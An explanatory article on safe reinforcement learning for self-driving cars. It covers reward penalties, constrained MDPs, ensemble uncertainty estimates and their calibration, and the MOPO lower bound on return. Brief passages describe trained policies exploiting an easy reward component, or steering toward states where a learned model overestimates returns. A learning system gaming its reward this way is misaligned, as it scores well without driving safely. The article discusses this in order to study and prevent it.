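# Uncertainty and trajectory penalties in safe reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles

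## Reinforcement learning for driving and where safety enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score for the outcome of each one. Autonomous vehicles use it mainly for motion planning, which means deciding where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds and how fast. Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that aim to keep the resulting behaviour within acceptable risk. Some lower the score where a learned model is unreliable, and others lower it where a predicted trajectory ends in danger.

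According to *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the alternatives, the dominant way to train driving software is still behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded expert driving. Its weakness is that small errors compound, because a car that drifts slightly off the lane centre soon meets situations that the expert never got into. Engineers now often add reinforcement learning as a second training stage to correct this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual method, in which engineers take a network trained by imitation, let it produce several candidate trajectories for the same scene, score them, and shift the network towards the better ones. Older work uses reinforcement learning to train planners for single tasks such as lane changing or merging. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025),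 in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, credit CarPlanner with being the first reinforcement-learning planner to beat both imitation and hand-written rules on nuPlan, a large benchmark of real-world driving data.

Nearly all of this work happens in simulation. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, argues that reinforcement learning requires a simulator in which other vehicles respond to what the car does, so replaying recorded traffic is not enough. Yang and colleagues found that tests on real vehicles are scarce and hard to compare because the vehicles, sensors, scenarios and metrics differ.

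### A car and a pedestrian

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres short of a crossing, while a pedestrian one metre from the kerb walks towards the road. The state, $s_t$, is everything about the scene at step $t$ that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's position and velocity, and the layout of the road. Every half second, the software chooses an action, $a_t$, which is to accelerate or brake. The scene then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the software receives a reward, $r_t$, a number that an engineer has assigned to that outcome, perhaps a small positive one for progress and a large negative one for hitting someone. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,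 not on how the car got there.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks them step by step, and the discounted sum is the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting reduces the penalty for an accident more the further ahead it lies. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision penalty of 100 four steps ahead counts in the return as $100 \times 0.9^4$, or about 66. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that undiscounted rewards are generally considered correct for a task with a definite end, such as a drive, but that nearly every paper they reviewed used discounting anyway because it helps training.

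A policy, $\pi$, maps what the vehicle observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. We assume for now that the vehicle observes the state itself. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the vehicle starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. If a network estimates $Q$ well for both actions at the crossing, the vehicle can choose between them by comparing two numbers.

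### Foreseeing a collision

Model-free methods learn those estimates directly from experience. The estimate for accelerating towards a pedestrian falls only after runs in which accelerating led to a collision, or to something similar enough for the network to generalise from. Such runs use only computing time in a simulator but could kill a pedestrian on a street, and *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives this danger as the reason simulation dominates.

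Model-based methods use a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. If no model is available in advance, the software learns one from data. Applying the model repeatedly to its own predictions produces a rollout. Suppose the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the pedestrian keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second. After five half-second predictions, the car has travelled 31 metres and is on the crossing, and the pedestrian is 2.5 metres into the 3.5-metre-wide lane, so the two collide in the rollout. If the car instead brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops more than 20 metres short of the crossing in the rollout.

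Predicting a collision in a rollout does not require recorded collisions. The model needs data on how cars accelerate and how people walk, which are plentiful, and the engineer supplies the test for whether two bodies overlap. A rollout can also reveal an irrecoverable state, from which every available action leads to a violation. For example, at 10 metres per second the car needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it cannot brake in time if someone is standing 5 metres ahead.

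This foresight depends on an accurate model, which is difficult to build for driving. Li and colleagues report that most work on motion planning is model-free, because accurate dynamics are hard to obtain when other road users react to the car. They also describe growing interest in world models, large networks that predict how a whole traffic scene evolves, and cite Think2Drive, a planner trained inside one, but warn that errors accumulate over long rollouts. Yang and colleagues add that many world models predict pixels or sensor readings, whereas a policy depends on the model predicting collisions and other road users' reactions correctly.

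### The price of a collision

Now let the pedestrian stand at the kerb, and suppose that on one approach in a hundred he steps out too late for an accelerating car to avoid him. Passing cleanly earns 10. Braking and waiting earns 8, because it takes longer, and carries no risk. A collision earns $-C$. The expected return from accelerating is

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times C = 9.9 - 0.01\,C .$$

Even with $C = 100$, ten times the reward of 10, accelerating is worth 8.9 and braking 8, so a perfectly trained policy accelerates and hits someone on one approach in a hundred. Braking is worth more only when $C$ exceeds 190.

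The same sum can run backwards, to find out how much risk a given penalty tolerates. Knox and colleagues do this with an indifference point, the probability $p$ of success at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe option:

$$G_{\text{safe}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} .$$

For $C = 100$ this gives $p = 108/110$, so accelerating has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than about one approach in 55 ends in a collision. To lower this threshold to one in a million, $C$ would have to be about two million.

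Published reward functions have failed far cruder checks. Knox and colleagues found that seven of the nine they could compare gave a higher score to a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination than to staying parked. They then calculated how many kilometres per collision a car must average under each function for driving to score as well as staying parked. All nine thresholds were below a rough estimate of the average for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score as well as staying parked. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, to which road standards hardly apply. The calculations cover research from 2021 and earlier and test only the reward functions, so a trained car may have driven better or worse than these thresholds.

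Early in training, when the policy drives badly, a huge collision penalty can teach it that the best thing to do is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Rare collisions pose another problem. If a collision happens once in a million approaches, a thousand simulated approaches will almost certainly contain none, so the penalty will not appear in the data, whatever its size.

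In practice, researchers adjust the reward weights until the car drives as they want. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error, and five years later Yang and colleagues still found the weights "usually hand-tuned". Yang and colleagues add that a combined score can rise because the policy exploits an easy component, without the overall driving improving.

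A penalty that applies only on contact also fails to distinguish a near miss from a comfortably safe pass, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) makes the same objection about the risky actions that lead up to a collision, and adds a separate risk term to the reward.

### A budget instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) takes safety out of the reward altogether. Each step now produces a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, which counts safety violations, and the engineer sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

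$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The single-reward version would maximise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - C c_t)]$ with $C$ fixed in advance. At the crossing, let a collision cost 1 and set the cost limit to $d = 0.001$. Always accelerating has an expected cost of 0.01, ten times the limit, so the constraint rules it out however much time it saves.

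The limit applies to an average, though. A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.001, so it satisfies the constraint. With these numbers it is also the optimal policy, which the engineer probably did not intend. Li and colleagues contrast methods that control accumulated cost in this way with hard constraints, which check every action and replace the unsafe ones. Hard constraints make driving safer and more conservative.

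A fixed collision penalty and a limit on collisions are closely related. Many CMDP algorithms subtract a multiple $\mu$ of the cost from the reward, raising $\mu$ while the policy is over its limit and lowering it when the policy is under. In the example, the right value of $\mu$ is 190, the same as the break-even penalty found earlier. With a limit, though, a person chooses a tolerable collision rate instead of a penalty. Engineers and regulators can argue sensibly about that rate, but it is much harder to judge whether the penalty for a collision should be 190 units of reward or 250.

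### Three kinds of uncertainty

The examples so far assumed a known risk of one in a hundred. Real software has to estimate the risk, and the estimate can be wrong in ways that need different remedies.

Some of the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the outcome itself is random. For example, two people may stand at the kerb in the same posture, looking the same way, and only one of them steps out. More data will improve the estimate of how often people step out, but it will not enable the software to predict which of the two will do so.

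Model uncertainty, which many papers call epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited training data. A dynamics model that has learned only from adults walking at a steady pace will still produce a prediction for a child chasing a ball, but there is little reason to trust that prediction. Training the model on recordings of running children would help reduce this uncertainty.

Perceptual uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the observation matches the real scene. For example, the car may not see a pedestrian because a van hides him or mud covers the lens. Even an excellent dynamics model will then predict the future of an empty crossing, because the pedestrian is missing from its input.

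*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates the uncertainty of a trained network from the unpredictable intentions of other road users and from sensor noise. These categories can overlap. For example, a camera network may miss a wheelchair user because its training data contained too few examples, which is model uncertainty within the perception system and perceptual uncertainty for the policy that relies on it.

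Papers use "model uncertainty" to describe different networks. Zhou and colleagues mean the value networks behind the driving policy. They train an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same task, and treat disagreement about $Q$ as a warning. The model-based methods that Li and colleagues list for learning from fixed datasets estimate the uncertainty of a dynamics model. In other work, the network predicts the probability of a collision, or the reward. At the crossing, uncertainty in the dynamics model concerns where the pedestrian will be in two seconds, while uncertainty in a value network concerns how the whole manoeuvre will turn out under the current policy.

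Uncertainty can either increase or reduce the reward. Yang and colleagues describe ExploreVLA, a system that adds reward where its world model is uncertain, so that training covers unfamiliar situations. This is a reasonable way to gather experience in a simulator, but a cautious policy for the road needs a penalty for uncertainty instead.

### What the car observes

An unseen pedestrian violates the assumption that the vehicle observes the state. The standard way to handle this is to use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which keeps the states, actions and rewards and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function. This function gives the probability $\Omega(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$ of receiving observation $o_{t+1}$ when the true state is $s_{t+1}$ and the previous action was $a_t$. Whether a collision occurs still depends on the true state, but the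 policy has access only to observations.

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) builds this gap into a driving simulator. The simulator's state holds the positions and velocities of all vehicles. The policy receives a coarse overhead image of the road, reduced to 100 grey values, and six numbers such as speed and distance from the lane centre. The experimenters can delete vehicles from the image while leaving them on the road.

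Memory can recover some of the information missing from a single observation. If the pedestrian was visible a second ago and has since walked behind the van, he appears in earlier images but not in the latest one. A policy that uses only the latest image acts as if he were no longer there.

### Where uncertainty can act

Suppose $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain a learned network is about accelerating towards the crossing. The engineer can subtract it from the reward and train on $r - \lambda u$, where the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward is lost per unit of uncertainty. In a CMDP, the uncertainty naturally goes in the constraint. The cost becomes $c + \kappa u$, so an action that looks harmless but is unfamiliar uses up part of the safety budget. With a dynamics model, the engineer can also heavily penalise any predicted trajectory that ends in an unsafe state, and uncertainty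 about the predictions affects which trajectories do.

All of these approaches take the software's picture of the scene as given. Grabowsky and colleagues note that most uncertainty-aware methods assume accurate observations. Their own experiment includes uncertainty in the observation by giving the policy, along with the image, a short code that indicates which vehicles may be missing.

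## Estimating how uncertain a learned model is

The penalty requires a value for $u(s,a)$, which an ordinary neural network does not provide, so it is usually estimated with an ensemble. Most of the examples below use a dynamics model, but the same estimators work on other networks.

### A network that predicts its own error

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, start with a single network that has two outputs. One is a mean $\mu$, the best guess, and the other is a variance $\sigma^2$, which describes how widely outcomes scatter around that guess. For each recorded outcome $y$, training minimises

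$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 .$$

The first term increases with the network's prediction error and decreases as the predicted variance grows. The second term increases with the predicted variance. If the predictions are typically off by half a metre, the sum is smallest at $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, so the network learns the size of its typical error without labels for it.

Where data are plentiful, this variance mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, such as differences in speed among pedestrians who look alike. Far from the data, the model extrapolates the variance, and its estimate can be much too small.

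### Five networks instead of one

A deep ensemble consists of several such networks, five by default, trained on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order. Training pulls the networks towards the same answer where there are many examples, but where there are few, their answers differ because each depends largely on the network's starting weights.

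At run time every network processes the same input. With $M$ networks, whose average prediction is $\bar\mu$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}} .$$

The mean of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates model uncertainty.

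Suppose five networks predict the gap between the car and a pedestrian as 12, 12.5, 11.5, 12 and 12 metres, each with a variance of 0.25. The predictions average 12 metres, and their squared differences from that average have a mean of 0.1. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the standard deviation is about 0.6 metres.

In a less familiar scene, the same networks predict 4, 12, 9, 15 and 10 metres, again with a variance of 0.25 each. The average is 10, and the squared differences from it are 36, 4, 1, 25 and 0, which average 13.2. Adding the 0.25 gives a total variance of 13.45, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 metres. The whole increase comes from disagreement between the networks. Recording more scenes of this kind should shrink the 13.2 but not the 0.25.

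An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much training, memory and run-time computation as a single network, although the networks can run in parallel.

Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, use five networks to model the dynamics of a simulated car. The inputs are the action, a processed image of the scene, and the car's yaw angle, lateral position and lateral velocity. Each network learns only the mean, and the engineers set the variance to a constant. The aleatoric term is therefore the same for a road with an erratic pedestrian as for an empty one, and the total uncertainty varies only with how much the networks disagree. Wu and colleagues use this total to decide how long a rollout to trust. In a small test on a one-dimensional curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the spread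 of networks trained only to predict a value was a worse estimate of uncertainty than an estimate that included learned variances.

### Bootstrapping, dropout and counting

Bootstrapping also makes the networks differ by training them on different data. From a dataset of $N$ examples, each network gets its own set of $N$, drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. A given example appears at least once with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, or about 63% for large $N$. If the recordings contain a single child running into the road, on average about two networks in five never train on that example, so their predictions for such a child may differ from the rest. A bootstrapped ensemble takes the same amount of computation as any other ensemble of the same size.

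Researchers disagree about whether the resampling helps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their networks worse, because each network was trained without more than a third of the distinct examples. They also found that random starting weights produced enough variety. But Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe bootstrapped ensembles as a particularly successful design for dynamics models.

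For driving, Zhou and colleagues train each of their value networks on a bootstrap sample of whole trajectories. They also draw the networks' initial values from a uniform distribution, so the estimates are far apart before training and stay apart where training has had little effect. In a new situation, the software counts how many networks assign a higher value to the learned policy's action than to a simpler baseline policy's action.

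Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed, estimates uncertainty with only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each update during training, and engineers normally disable it afterward. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network repeatedly, and takes the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. It needs about as much training and memory as an ordinary network, but twenty samples require twenty passes at run time. In effect, the samples form an ensemble whose members share their weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that separately trained networks matched or significantly outperformed dropout on their tests. They also pointed out that the spread depends on the dropout rate, so if an engineer fixes that rate without reference to the data, the spread is hard to interpret as a measure of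 what the data leave unknown.

Estimating uncertainty from visit counts requires no training, and at run time it needs only a lookup that takes almost no computation. The software counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data, $n(s,a)$, and sets the uncertainty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate at which the error of an average shrinks. If one pedestrian in a hundred steps out, an estimate of that rate from 100 observations is typically off by about one percentage point, and one from 10,000 observations by about a tenth of a point.

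Driving states are difficult to count because they hardly ever repeat exactly. An engineer can sort them into bins, but ten bins for each of six variables already make a million combinations, most of them empty. Coarser bins would treat a pedestrian at the kerb and one two metres behind it as the same case. Zhou and colleagues use a training count only as an extra check that keeps the learned policy from acting in states with extremely little data.

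### Which measure tracks the error?

There are several ways to turn the networks' outputs into a penalty. MOPO, a 2020 method that lowers the reward where its dynamics model is uncertain, uses the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. Because this measure ignores disagreement between the networks, it is 0.5 metres in both pedestrian scenes above, even though the predictions range over one metre in the first and eleven in the second. *VIPO* (2025), a related method, repeats MOPO's argument that this measure captures both model uncertainty and randomness, but nothing in the calculation ensures that it rises where data are scarce.

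Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty measures with the true error of the dynamics model on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In a transfer test, they trained the networks on data from one policy and evaluated them on data from other policies. In a rollout test, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed those policies' actions in the real simulator. The rollout test is closer to how a penalty is used, because training pushes a policy toward states where the model overestimates returns.

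The table gives rank correlations with the true error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions in the same order as their errors, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, rollout | Hopper, rollout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
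| Largest gap between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The two weakest measures depend on the full shape of the networks' predicted probability distributions, which the networks estimate less reliably than the means. Total standard deviation performs slightly better than the other measures overall. It is also easier to tune because it changes little when an engineer adds networks, whereas adding a network can increase the largest gap between networks but never reduce it. Lu and colleagues found no single best number of networks.

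The largest predicted standard deviation does surprisingly well for a measure that ignores disagreement. One likely reason is that both simulators are deterministic, so any variance a network predicts must come from its own errors. On a road, the measure would also be high for a pedestrian who is equally likely to cross or wait, even if the network had trained on millions of recordings of such pedestrians.

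Lu and colleagues also tested whether the measures detect errors or unfamiliar inputs. They scored each with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Total standard deviation reached 0.90 at finding the 10% of predictions with the largest errors, but only 0.79 at finding the 10% farthest from the training data. Networks can sometimes generalise correctly to distant states, so an ensemble may agree there because its predictions are right, whereas a visit count would still penalise those states.

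A measure that detects model error well can still be poor at detecting danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested a three-network ensemble on a simulated robot moving among obstacles that it could only partly observe. Disagreement between the networks separated collision states from safe ones with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.97 for a small network trained on past collisions. Disagreement was high where motion was hard to predict, but collisions happened close to obstacles, whether or not the motion there was predictable. Penalising disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, though with 200 episodes per setting (52 collisions against 68), chance could explain much of the difference. The weak link between disagreement and collisions is the more useful result, but it comes from one simple two-dimensional environment.

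### Ranking errors and measuring their size

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if outcomes fall within its stated ranges at the predicted rate. For a normal distribution, about 68% of outcomes should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction and 95% within two. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a vague forecast can be perfectly calibrated and a network with small errors can still understate them. It is also separate from how well the estimates rank predictions by uncertainty. Dividing every standard deviation in a calibrated model by ten preserves the ranking but makes the stated ranges far too narrow.

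*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports this combination of good ranking and bad scale in a published dynamics model for a four-legged robot. The model was introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025). Over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, and it ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, where 68% should have.

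The estimates were too small by a factor that grew with the length of the rollout. Singh had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368 steps to bring coverage back to 68%. A larger penalty weight could correct a constant factor, but no single weight can correct all of these. A penalty that is about right for the next step is therefore far too small two seconds ahead.

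Part of the shortfall comes from how the software produces a rollout. At each step it averages the five members' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage after 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

The opposite problem, predicted futures that spread more widely than the real system's, can occur when the software picks a random ensemble member at every step. Model error then enters the rollout as if it were real randomness. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe this procedure as typical. Their alternative, Infoprop, treats the members' predictions as noisy measurements of the same quantity and combines them into one estimate. It also adds up the uncertainty as the rollout proceeds and stops once the sum passes a threshold.

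The members' predicted variances in the four-legged robot's model were also wrong. Instead of minimising the two-term formula given earlier, the code drew a random sample from each predicted distribution and minimised the sample's squared error. On average that error is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma=0$, so training drove the predicted variance towards zero however random the outcomes were. The published method uses only disagreement as its penalty, so this fault did not affect the policy directly, but it would have disabled a penalty based on the largest predicted standard deviation.

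Engineers can recalibrate an ensemble by comparing its uncertainty estimates with recorded outcomes and rescaling them. Singh fitted a separate factor for each rollout length on nine recorded episodes and tested the factors on a tenth episode. This restored coverage at one standard deviation, but at 100 steps the two-standard-deviation interval contained only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. Large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and for a car these errors matter most. Rescaling gave mixed results on episodes that the networks had not trained on. Singh's measurements cover one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so they do not show how much the miscalibration would affect behaviour.

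### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals only errors that the networks don't all share. Five networks trained only on walking adults may all predict that a running child will slow to walking speed. The networks may also share an architecture that is too simple for the task, or inputs that omit something important, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. Adding more networks of the same kind would repeat these errors.

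Networks that share parts underestimate their errors even more. To save computation, the robot model that Singh tested passes every input through one common network, and only small output layers differ between members. Each member shares about 89% of its parameters with the others, so an error in the common part affects all five. Singh found that fully independent networks reduced the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of about 1.8, but they needed 3.5 times as many parameters and still underestimated their errors.

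Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in dynamics models that work from camera images. These models compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how those numbers change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on four simulated robot tasks, with an ensemble of five predictors for each. They ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then replayed the same actions in the simulator to obtain the true body positions. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement among the predictors started high but quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing.

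Berger and colleagues attribute this to rollouts drifting towards states that resemble the training data. It is as if a child chasing a ball turned, within a few steps, into an adult walking steadily, a case for which all five networks make similar predictions. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions, so a policy trained on these rollouts could learn to rely on outcomes that would not happen. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from plots of a few selected rollouts, and Berger and colleagues describe it as observations rather than definitive findings.

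## Subtracting model uncertainty from the reward

A policy trained on rollouts earns reward for whatever the dynamics model predicts, even when the prediction is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a gap in traffic will open, the policy earns a high reward for driving at the gap and learns to do it. If the car kept gathering experience, it would soon collect data showing that the gap stays shut, and this would correct the model, but a fixed set of recordings provides no such correction. A penalty for uncertainty therefore matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed dataset. This approach suits driving because recordings of human drivers are plentiful and trial and error on the road is dangerous.

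Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry, and the model predicts a reward of 10 for overtaking and 6 for following. The recordings contain few overtakes on roads like this one, so the uncertainty $u$ is 3.6 for overtaking and 0.3 for following. Under the penalised reward $r - \lambda u$, the two actions are worth the same when

$$10 - 3.6\lambda = 6 - 0.3\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{4}{3.3} \approx 1.2 .$$

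| Penalty weight λ | Overtaking | Following | Better action |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | overtake |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.85 | overtake |
| 1 | 6.4 | 5.7 | overtake |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 5.55 | follow |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.4 | follow |

Adding the same amount to both uncertainties would leave the switch at 1.2, because only the difference between them affects the choice. But if the estimator understated both by a factor of ten, the switch would move to about 12, and a car with a weight of 2 would overtake.

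### How model error becomes lost return

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) bound the gap between the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$, and its expected return in reality, $\eta(\pi)$. They derive MOPO's penalty from this bound.

Imagine a drive in which the model generates the first $j$ steps and reality supplies the rest. With $j = 0$ the whole drive is real and the expected return is $\eta(\pi)$. As $j$ grows without limit, the expected return approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$. Raising $j$ by one hands a single extra step to the model. Nothing before that step changes, and everything after it follows the real dynamics, so the return changes only because the model may choose a different next state from the one reality would have produced. The size of the change depends on

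$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{model}}\big[V_\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{reality}}\big[V_\pi(s')\big],$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value function in the real world. Adding up the changes for all $j$, with discounting, gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Delta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expectation on the right is over the states that the policy visits in the model, and software can generate as many of these as needed.

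At the pedestrian crossing, suppose the value of the next state is 10 if the pedestrian stays on the kerb and −100 if he steps out. The probability that he steps out is 1% under the model, but the true probability is 3%. The model's expected value is then $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100 = 8.9$, the true expected value is $0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 100 = 6.7$, and $\Delta$ is 2.2.

In practice nobody can compute $\Delta$, because it depends on the real value function. Yu and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound on its size that depends only on the model's error. Suppose that every state's value lies between $-c$ and $c$. Let $d(s,a)$ be the largest difference between a function's expectation under the model and its expectation under the real dynamics, over all functions with values between −1 and 1. Then $|\Delta(s,a)| \le c\,d(s,a)$. At the crossing, the difference is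 largest for the function that is 1 if the pedestrian stays and −1 if he steps out. An error of two percentage points in the probability that he steps out changes this function's expectation by 0.04. With $c = 100$, the bound on $\Delta$ is 4, compared with an actual value of 2.2.

If $u(s,a)$ is at least $d(s,a)$ everywhere, and $\lambda = \gamma c$, it follows that

$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

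The penalised return in the model is therefore a lower bound on the real return for any policy. Training on the penalised reward is a search for the policy with the highest lower bound.

The distance $d$ is usually called total variation, but many textbooks use that name for a quantity half as large, the largest difference in the probability of any one event. The appendix to *MOPO* treats the two as equal. At the crossing, the smaller quantity is 0.02, which would give a bound of 2, below the real error of 2.2. An engineer who uses the smaller quantity has to double $\lambda$ to keep the guarantee.

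Another version of the bound uses ordinary distance. If the value changes by at most $L$ per metre between two states, $u$ only has to be at least the distance between the predicted and real next states, and $\lambda$ becomes $\gamma L$. Yu and colleagues prefer the version based on probabilities because an engineer generally cannot verify that the value is smooth. On a road it probably isn't, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash.

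The floor also limits how much worse the learned policy can be than its rivals. Let $\varepsilon(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of $u$ along a policy's rollouts. If training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return, then for every other policy $\pi$

$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi).$$

The real return of $\hat\pi$ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of $\pi$. The penalised return of $\pi$ is its return in the model minus $\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$. The model may understate the real return of $\pi$ by another $\lambda\varepsilon(\pi)$, so the two amounts together give the factor of 2.

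Let $\pi$ be the policy of the human drivers who made the recordings. The model should be accurate for what they did, so $\varepsilon(\pi)$ should be small, and the learned policy should earn nearly as much reward as they would. The size of the possible shortfall depends on $\lambda$, which can be very large. If rewards lie between −100 and 100 and $\gamma = 0.9$, values can reach 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 900. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step then allows a shortfall of 18, which exceeds the car's reward of 10 for passing the crossing cleanly.

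### What stands in for the bound

The guarantee holds only if $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, including those missing from the recorded data. Being right on average isn't enough, because training steers the policy toward states and actions where $u$ is too small. If every member of an ensemble mistakes a running child for a walking one, $u$ is small even though the error is large.

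Yu and colleagues assume in their analysis that an oracle supplies $u$, but their implementation estimates it with a heuristic. They train seven networks, keep the five with the lowest error on held-out data, and set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any of the five predicts. They acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They also tune $\lambda$ by hand instead of setting it to $\gamma c$, because $\lambda$ needs to be larger if the heuristic understates the error and smaller if it overstates it.

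Besides being inexact, MOPO's heuristic penalises aleatoric uncertainty, while the bound requires a penalty only for model uncertainty. Because $d$ compares two distributions, it is zero wherever the model predicts the randomness correctly. For example, if the model correctly gives a pedestrian equal chances of crossing and waiting, $d$ is zero but the predicted standard deviation is high.

Later descriptions of MOPO differ on how it measures uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in "MOPO-style methods" as typically the disagreement within an ensemble. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement* (2024) calls the original measure "max aleatory", which is closer to what the code computes. The textbook's description does fit MOPO-PPO, the successor that *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes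 Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* introduced for real robots. MOPO-PPO penalises model uncertainty and trains the policy with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots, using recordings of robots running forward. Two of the tasks below also required the policy to run forward. The other two instead rewarded it for jumping or for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The figures are average returns.

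| Penalty | HalfCheetah, running | Walker2d, walking | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
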